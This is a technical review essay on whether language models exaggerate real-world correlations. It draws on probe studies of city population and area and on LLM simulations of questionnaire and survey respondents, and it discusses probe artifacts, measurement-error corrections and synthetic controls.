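Takagi and colleagues propose that the asymmetry between attributes comes from how often each is mentioned. They cite Mallen and colleagues (2023), who found that models remember popular facts better, and suggest that less prominent attributes become mixed with the memory of related ones. A biography nearly always gives a birth year but often leaves out the year a person started work, so the model may learn the starting year mostly through the birth year.

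Compression can produce this. As another illustration, suppose the model has room for only one number about each place, and errors in population count four times as much as errors in area because the text states population four times as often. The number that minimises the total error is proportional to $p + 0.17a$, so area, the rarer attribute, is represented almost entirely by population. This number has a correlation of 0.99 with population and 0.67 with area, whereas both correlations would be 0.89 if the text stated the two attributes equally often.

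This explanation is untested, because Takagi and colleagues didn't count how often the training text states each attribute. It also seems to fit some pairs of attributes better than others. For example, encyclopedia entries on towns usually give both population and area, so it isn't obvious that population is stated much more often. The asymmetry doesn't require this explanation either, since the partial correlations have other possible explanations.

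*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) shows how researchers could obtain the missing counts. It uses OLMo, a family of models whose developers publish the training text, its order during training and copies of the models saved along the way. For each kind of fact, the study counts how often the subject and object, such as a city and its country, occur in the same training sequence. It then tests whether a single linear function can turn the model's representation of the subject into that of the object.

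Such functions were much more likely to exist for kinds of facts with a high average count. Above a certain threshold, the model was very likely to have a good one, even early in training. This supports part of the frequency explanation, because it links how often text states a fact to how a model represents it. It doesn't show that models reuse the directions of common attributes for rare ones.

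To test that in OLMo, a researcher could:

1. Count how often each place's name occurs near its area and near its population.
2. Form two groups of places with equally frequent names and populations, but with areas that the text states often in one group and rarely in the other.
3. Match the groups on the correlation between area and population, then fit an area probe and measure its contamination in each.

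If frequency matters, contamination should be lower for towns whose area appears often in the training text. Testing copies of the model from earlier in training could show whether contamination falls as the model sees more of these mentions. But mentions of a number are harder to count than mentions of a name, because a text may give an area in square kilometres or square miles, populations change between censuses, and a matching number near a town's name may refer to something else.

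Training small models on text about invented towns would avoid these problems and could also test the other explanations. If the overlap between area and population comes from compression, making the two independent in that text should remove most of it, but not if the overlap comes from a common code for magnitude. If frequency causes the asymmetry, stating area more often than population should reverse it.

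## Whether models exaggerate real-world correlations

If a model stores correlated facts together, or learns rare facts through common ones, it may treat populous places as larger than they are. Takagi and colleagues conclude that models do exaggerate real-world correlations in this way, but their scores don't measure exaggeration directly. The studies that come closer to measuring it are about questionnaires rather than cities.

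### What counts as amplification

A model amplifies a correlation if two attributes are more strongly correlated in the model than in the world. Let $p$ and $a$ be the true populations and areas of a set of places, and let $\hat p$ and $\hat a$ be the model's values for the same places. For a positive natural correlation, amplification means

$$r(\hat p, \hat a) > r(p, a).$$

The model's values can come from its answers or from two probes, one for each attribute. Answers and probe readings can differ, so each needs its own test.

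With many pairs of attributes, we can plot each pair's correlation in the model against its correlation in the world and fit a line. A slope above 1 means that the model exaggerates correlations in general. If three pairs correlate at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 in the world and at 0.15, 0.45 and 0.75 in the model, the slope is 1.5. The line's intercept estimates the correlation in the model between attributes that are uncorrelated in the world.

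The slope is necessary because a common alternative does not measure how strong the correlations are. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) compares real and simulated survey answers. For one of its two measures, it lists the correlations from each source and then correlates the two lists. In the example above, that measure would be 1, the maximum, even though every correlation in the model is 1.5 times as strong as the real one.

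Birth year and start of work already correlate at 0.980 in the real world, so a model can barely exaggerate their correlation. It could exaggerate the correlation between area and population much more, because the real-world value is 0.574.

### What the cross-attribute scores measure

Takagi and colleagues call the amplification systematic in their abstract. Their evidence is that some scores in the matrix of sources and targets match or exceed the natural correlations. But each score compares a probe's output with a true value, such as the area probe's output with the true population. Only one of the two quantities comes from the model, so the score isn't a correlation between two attributes in the model.

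The table shows how far apart the two measures can be. The natural correlation is 0.574 in every row.

| What the model does | Area probe's output with true population | Area reading with population reading |
|---|---|---|
| Stores both numbers correctly on separate directions | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Stores both correctly, using a shared code | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Uses one vague impression of size for both | 0.50 | 1.00 |

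As in the earlier comparison of explanations, a shared code gives a score of 1 regardless of how strongly the two attributes correlate in the world. The correlation between the model's values for the two attributes still matches the real-world correlation, so a model whose values are all correct can get a score that looks like extreme amplification.

In the last row, the model represents only a rough estimate of each place's size, which correlates at 0.50 with both true area and true population. The model uses this estimate for both attributes, so its two readings are identical, but the score is below the natural correlation. A high score is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for amplification.

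A direct test would take four steps:

1. Apply the area probe to questions about area for all 777 places.
2. Apply the population probe to questions about population for the same places.
3. Correlate the two sets of outputs.
4. Compare the result with the correlation between the true areas and populations of those 777 places.

Takagi and colleagues needed the outputs from the first two steps for the diagonal of their matrix, so the test wouldn't require running the models again. Testing the models' answers instead of their activations would mean replacing the probes' outputs with the numbers the models give.

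Probe errors complicate the comparison because, if the two probes' errors are unrelated, their outputs will correlate less strongly than the true values do. With an accuracy of 0.818 for each probe, the average for Llama 3.1 8B, we would expect a correlation of 0.574 × 0.818², or 0.38. A result of 0.57 would suggest that the errors in area and population are correlated, but it would not count as amplification. The way researchers fit probes can push the result in the other direction.

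### Why a probe's predictions correlate too strongly

Suppose an activation has one entry for population and one for area, and each entry also contains random noise:

$$x_1 = p + e_1, \qquad x_2 = a + e_2.$$

All four quantities on the right have variance 1, and $p$ and $a$ correlate at 0.574. The noise lowers the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 0.29. The linear predictions with the smallest squared errors are

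$$\hat p = 0.455\,x_1 + 0.156\,x_2, \qquad \hat a = 0.156\,x_1 + 0.455\,x_2.$$

When the population entry is unreliable, a large area is some evidence of a large population, so the population estimate uses the area entry. The area estimate uses the population entry for the same reason, so the two estimates correlate at 0.77.

Like the compressed representations described earlier, the estimates preserve more of a place's overall size than of the difference between its population and its area.

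The weaker the signal, the larger the effect:

| Noise variance | Correlation between the two entries | Correlation between the two predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

A ridge penalty has a similar effect even without noise. If $\lambda$ equals the number of places in the training set, ridge regression gives the same weights, 0.455 and 0.156, and the predictions correlate at 0.88. PLS, the method Takagi and colleagues use, can raise the correlation further, to 0.96 with noiseless entries and only one component.

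In all these cases the model keeps population and area completely separate, and the probes create the exaggeration. Fitting the probes on places whose areas and populations are uncorrelated would prevent this. In the example with a noise variance of 1, the weights would become 0.5 and 0, and the predictions for ordinary places would correlate at 0.29. If probes fitted this way still gave predictions that correlated above 0.574, the activations would be the likely cause.

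### Answering questionnaires for 272 students

*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (Hsu, Chou and Chen, 2026) is the closest direct test of amplification. It uses data from 272 university students in Taiwan who completed seven questionnaires on subjects such as empathy, mood, personality and loneliness. The questionnaires contain 114 items, which form 16 subscales.

The researchers put one student's answers to one questionnaire in the prompt, then asked the model to answer an item from another questionnaire as that student would. They took the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, and repeated this with each of the seven questionnaires in the prompt. They tested seven base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and a version of each that had been further trained to follow instructions.

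For subscales from different questionnaires, they correlated the students' real scores on one with the model's scores on the other. They then compared these correlations with those between the students' real scores on both. Pairing a real score with one from the model makes sense here because the real score comes from the answers in the prompt, so it belongs to the person the model is simulating.

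Small models understated the correlations and large ones exaggerated them. The slope was 0.52 for the smallest instruction-trained Qwen model and 1.53 (95% interval 1.32 to 1.66) for the largest. The median intercept across the models was 0.10, so subscales unrelated among the students tended to be slightly correlated in the models' answers.

Some exaggeration is expected with this design, because two students who gave the same answers in the prompt always receive the same predictions, even if they differ in ways those answers don't reveal. With one model, Hsu and colleagues instead averaged the answer options, weighted by their probabilities. This gave a similar slope, and such students would still receive the same predictions.

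### Correcting for measurement error

People also answer questionnaires inconsistently, which weakens the correlations between their scores. If two traits truly correlate at 0.50 and each questionnaire has a reliability of 0.75, the observed correlation is 0.50 × 0.75, or about 0.38. A model that reproduced the true correlation would have a slope of 1.33 without exaggerating how strongly the traits are related.

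The standard correction divides each observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\alpha_x\,\alpha_y}}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is Cronbach's alpha, which estimates a scale's reliability from how consistently people answer its items. Hsu and colleagues corrected the students' correlations but not the models'. Treating each questionnaire as one scale, they found slopes of 1.19 to 1.39 for models with at least 7 billion parameters and concluded that amplification persists after the correction.

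An appendix gives a less settled picture. These are the corrected slopes for the same models when the analysis uses subscales and gradually leaves out the less reliable ones:

| Scales included | Pairs | Range of slopes | Mean slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 subscales | 116–120 | 0.62–0.92 | 0.79 |
| 12 subscales with alpha of at least 0.60 | 62–66 | 0.78–1.05 | 0.92 |
| 9 subscales with alpha of at least 0.70 | 36 | 0.80–1.05 | 0.94 |
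| 5 subscales with alpha of at least 0.80 | 10 | 1.22–1.36 | 1.30 |
| 7 whole questionnaires | 21 | 1.19–1.39 | 1.26 |

With all 16 subscales, the amplification disappears. Hsu and colleagues attribute this to four personality subscales that have only two items each. Cronbach's alpha is unstable for such short scales, and if the estimate is too low, the correction makes the students' correlations too strong. The explanation is reasonable, but removing those four subscales raises the mean slope only to 0.92. The mean is above 1 only in the two analyses with the fewest pairs.

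The analysis of whole questionnaires also combines items that measure different things, such as positive and negative mood or five separate personality traits, so it's unclear what the reliability of the total means. The larger models clearly exaggerate the correlations in the students' scores, but whether they exaggerate the correlations between the underlying traits depends on the choice of scales.

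### Probe readings and the synthetic control

Hsu and colleagues also measured amplification in the activations of nine of the models. They took the activation at the last token before the model's answer and fitted ridge probes to predict the student's answer to the item. They averaged the predictions into subscale scores and calculated a slope as before.

| Model | Probe slope | Answer slope |
|---|---|---|
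| Qwen 0.5B Instruct | 1.47 | 0.52 |
| Llama 1B Instruct | 1.44 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 3B Instruct | 1.38 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3B Instruct | 1.63 | 0.85 |
| Qwen 7B Instruct | 1.65 | 1.41 |
| Llama 8B Base | 1.63 | 1.00 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 1.70 | 1.35 |
| Qwen 14B Base | 1.70 | 1.28 |
| Qwen 14B Instruct | 1.77 | 1.53 |

The probe slopes run from 1.38 to 1.77, and the answer slopes from 0.52 to 1.53. All the models appear to exaggerate the correlations internally, but the smaller ones appear to lose the exaggeration before they answer. Hsu and colleagues use "readout attenuation" only as a name for the measured gap and don't claim to have found a mechanism.

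Part of the gap comes from comparing continuous predictions with whole-number answers. When the researchers rounded the probes' predictions for individual items, the mean slope fell from 1.60 to 0.71, and every model's slope was below 1. The mean slope for the answers was 1.01. But rounding can also erase most of the differences between students, because ridge predictions stay close to the average.

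To find out how much the probes inflate the slopes, Hsu and colleagues built a synthetic control with a known answer:

1. Generate 16 scores for each of 272 imaginary people, with the same correlations as the students' scores.
2. Turn each person's scores into an artificial activation by multiplying them by a random matrix.
3. Add noise.
4. Fit the same kind of ridge probe and calculate the slope.

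No language model is involved, and nothing in the artificial activations exaggerates the correlations, so an unbiased method should give a slope of 1. These are the average slopes across four sizes of activation:

| Signal relative to noise | Recovered slope |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.03–1.11 |
| 3 | 1.07–1.16 |
| 1 | 1.14–1.22 |
| 0.3 | 1.30–1.32 |
| 0.1 | 1.39–1.56 |

When the signal is weak, the probes alone can therefore produce slopes of about 1.5. These probes still reproduce the pattern of stronger and weaker correlations almost perfectly, so a good match to the human pattern doesn't rule out inflation. The signal in the real activations may well be weak, because when probes predicted subscale scores directly from Llama 8B Instruct, their predictions had an average correlation of only 0.29 with the students' real scores.

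Subtracting the inflation requires an estimate of each model's signal strength. Hsu and colleagues took theirs from a separate analysis of how reliably they could find a direction for each trait, which gave baselines of 1.11 to 1.48. The excess over the baseline ranged from −0.09 for Qwen 3B Instruct to +0.66 for Qwen 14B Instruct, with a mean of +0.27. Hsu and colleagues are more confident in the conference abstract, where they use a single baseline of about 1.3, which all nine probe slopes exceed. In the full paper, they call the adjusted slopes approximate.

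The excess for the largest model, Qwen 14B Instruct, doesn't depend entirely on the estimate of signal strength. Even the highest slope in the synthetic control, 1.56, would leave an excess of 0.21. But the control's artificial activations contain a noisy version of all 16 scores, while a real prompt contains answers to only one questionnaire. The probe has to predict the other scores from those answers, which could inflate the correlations further.

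A better control would fit ridge regression to the answers in the prompt, without a language model. If its predictions also had slopes of 1.7, the regression could explain the result without any exaggeration in the activations. The probe slopes also use student correlations that weren't corrected for measurement error, which could account for some of the excess.

In a separate analysis, Hsu and colleagues came closer to measuring overlap between directions. They set a student's answers on one subscale to their highest or lowest values, filled in the rest at random, and took the difference between the resulting activations as the direction for that subscale. Because the other answers were random, correlations among the students couldn't create overlap between these directions.

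In Qwen 14B Instruct, subscales that correlated more strongly among the students also had directions that overlapped more. The correlation between the two patterns was 0.66, compared with at most 0.14 in the seven base models. The slope for Qwen 14B Instruct was 0.77, so the overlap grew less steeply than the human correlations did. This doesn't support the idea that the model amplifies those correlations, but it doesn't rule it out, because an angle between directions isn't a correlation between readings.

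### Removing noise or real differences

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From Five Dimensions to Many*, found amplification in larger models and explained it as the removal of noise. They gave the models 20 answers about personality from each of 816 people in China and asked for that person's answers to nine other questionnaires. All 12 versions of the models they tested had slopes above 1. The slope for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was 1.42.

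In their account, the model acts as an idealised participant who never misreads an item or loses concentration. They give four pieces of evidence:

- The models' answers had an average Cronbach's alpha of 0.87, compared with 0.75 for the people's.
- Correcting the human correlations for measurement error brought the slopes close to 1.0.
- Among 309 people who didn't rush their answers, correlations were somewhat stronger, with a slope of 1.08 relative to the full sample.
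- Adding random noise to the predictions of an ordinary linear regression lowered its slope from 1.55 to 1.12.

The correction is the best of these. A reliability of 0.75 would by itself produce a slope of about 1/0.75, or 1.33, which accounts for most of the 1.42. Hsu and colleagues object that their slopes stay above 1 after correction, and they suggest that the difference arises because Liu and colleagues put only personality answers in the prompt. But Liu and colleagues corrected subscales, and the subscale analysis by Hsu and colleagues mostly gives slopes of about 1 or less, so the two sets of results are closer than their conclusions suggest.

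The models' answers aren't perfectly consistent either. If their reliability is 0.87, we could correct their correlations too. With the average reliabilities, Gemini's slope of 1.41 among the nine predicted questionnaires would fall to about 1.41 × 0.75 / 0.87, or 1.22. Hsu and colleagues defend correcting only the human correlations, arguing that a model has no equivalent of a person's measurement error.

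However, high consistency may not mean low noise. A model that tends to agree with every statement will look consistent on a scale where agreement always means the same thing, but inconsistent when some items are reversed, such as "I rarely worry" on an anxiety scale. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) examined 29 questionnaires and found a correlation of −0.95 between the share of reversed items and the consistency of the models' answers.

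The linear regression suggests another explanation. It amplifies correlations without any understanding of psychology, because it predicts the same score for everyone who gave the same personality answers. This removes measurement error, but also real differences between those people.

Suppose that scores for neuroticism and anxiety correlate at 0.50, and both have a reliability of 0.75. Without measurement error, the correlation would be 0.67. If a model gave the same anxiety score to everyone with the same neuroticism score, and higher anxiety scores to more neurotic people, the correlation could reach 1. Removing measurement error explains an increase up to 0.67, but any further increase removes real variation, since some neurotic people aren't especially anxious. Adding random noise to the predictions lowers the correlation in either case, so it can't show whether the model left out measurement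 error or real variation.

Liu and colleagues also found that models with higher slopes predicted individuals better, which they take as a sign that amplification is useful rather than an artefact. The finding may instead reflect the difference between predicting individuals and reproducing a population. The best prediction for one person is the average for similar people, but a realistic population also includes people who differ from that average. The same predictions can therefore be accurate for individuals and still exaggerate correlations across the group.

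### Correlations in other simulated surveys

Other simulations of survey respondents show the same exaggeration. In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026) gave models detailed profiles of participants in three surveys about misinformation. The models rated how far each person would believe a false claim and, in a separate query, how willing the person would be to share it. The researchers also tested how well a regression on the profiles predicted the belief ratings.

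| Survey | Correlation of belief and sharing, people | Same, simulated | R² for belief, people | Same, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public health | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.83 |
| Climate change | 0.42 | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Pandemic politics | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.74 |

Measurement error in people's ratings of belief can't plausibly explain the whole difference between an R² of 0.83 and one of 0.07, because the ratings would need a reliability of only about 0.08. The simulated people probably lack both the noise in real ratings and real differences between people that the profiles don't record.

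The size of the gap is less certain because Choi and colleagues averaged the ratings across models before calculating these figures, which can raise correlations. For example, if belief and sharing correlated at 0.50 in each of ten models, and the rest of the variation were unrelated from one model to the next, they would correlate at 0.91 after averaging.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, asked 37 models to complete a survey about work and organisational change that 263 Lithuanian employees had answered. The models' answers varied too little and were too coherent. In four of seven cases, the simulated data showed a significant indirect effect that was absent from the human data. Exaggerated correlations can cause this kind of false finding. The best model reproduced the statistical properties of the survey about as well as a Gaussian copula, a standard statistical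 method, fitted to other people's answers.

A follow-up, *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), reports a median correlation of 0.36 between survey items in language models' answers, compared with 0.22 among all 263 employees. It also tests what it calls decision models, which came closer, at 0.28. But in most of those samples, the correlations followed one general direction instead of the survey's subscales. A model can therefore nearly match the average strength of human correlations and still misrepresent how particular attributes are related.

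Generating answers for several respondents in one request can also exaggerate correlations. Robinson (2026), in *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data*, used 2,000 profiles from the European Social Survey to compare requests covering one respondent with requests covering ten. Covering ten increased the average error in the correlations by 48% to 58% for Qwen3.8-27B and by 114% to 127% for Llama 3.3 70B, mainly by making relationships too strong. When Robinson kept the same earlier answers but paired them differently, the correlations among later answers changed, so the model was picking up relationships from the text it had already produced.

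This can't explain the amplification in the students' questionnaires, because Hsu and colleagues asked for one item at a time. Liu and colleagues got the same slope of 1.42 from Gemini when they asked each question separately. But when someone asks a model for a whole table of cities at once, the correlations could come partly from the earlier rows and not from how the model stores facts about each city.

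### The verdict on answers

Language models usually exaggerate correlations when they answer questionnaires as people described in the prompt. Researchers have found this in several surveys and in models from many developers, though the smallest models that Hsu and colleagues tested understated correlations. Some of the gap arises because noise in people's answers weakens the correlations in human data, and some probably arises because the models leave out real differences between people.

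Whether models exaggerate correlations in their answers about facts of entities remains untested. The survey results may not carry over, because a model has to infer a student's loneliness from the student's other answers but may have memorised both San Diego's population and its area. Where a model has memorised both numbers, its answers should correlate about as strongly as the real values do. Exaggeration is more likely for obscure places, where the model may guess both numbers from a single estimate of the place's overall size. Researchers could test this by comparing the correlation between answers with the correlation between the real values, separately for famous and obscure places.

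### The verdict on activations

The evidence doesn't establish that activations exaggerate real-world correlations. Takagi and colleagues show that some probes pick up more than one attribute, but not that the activations exaggerate the correlation between those attributes. Hsu and colleagues measure a quantity that could show exaggeration, but their probes inflate it by an uncertain amount. Some of the excess in the largest models may be real, since their slopes are higher than any in the synthetic control. To attribute it to the activations, researchers would need a control that matches the information in the prompt, or probes fitted to data in which the attributes are uncorrelated.
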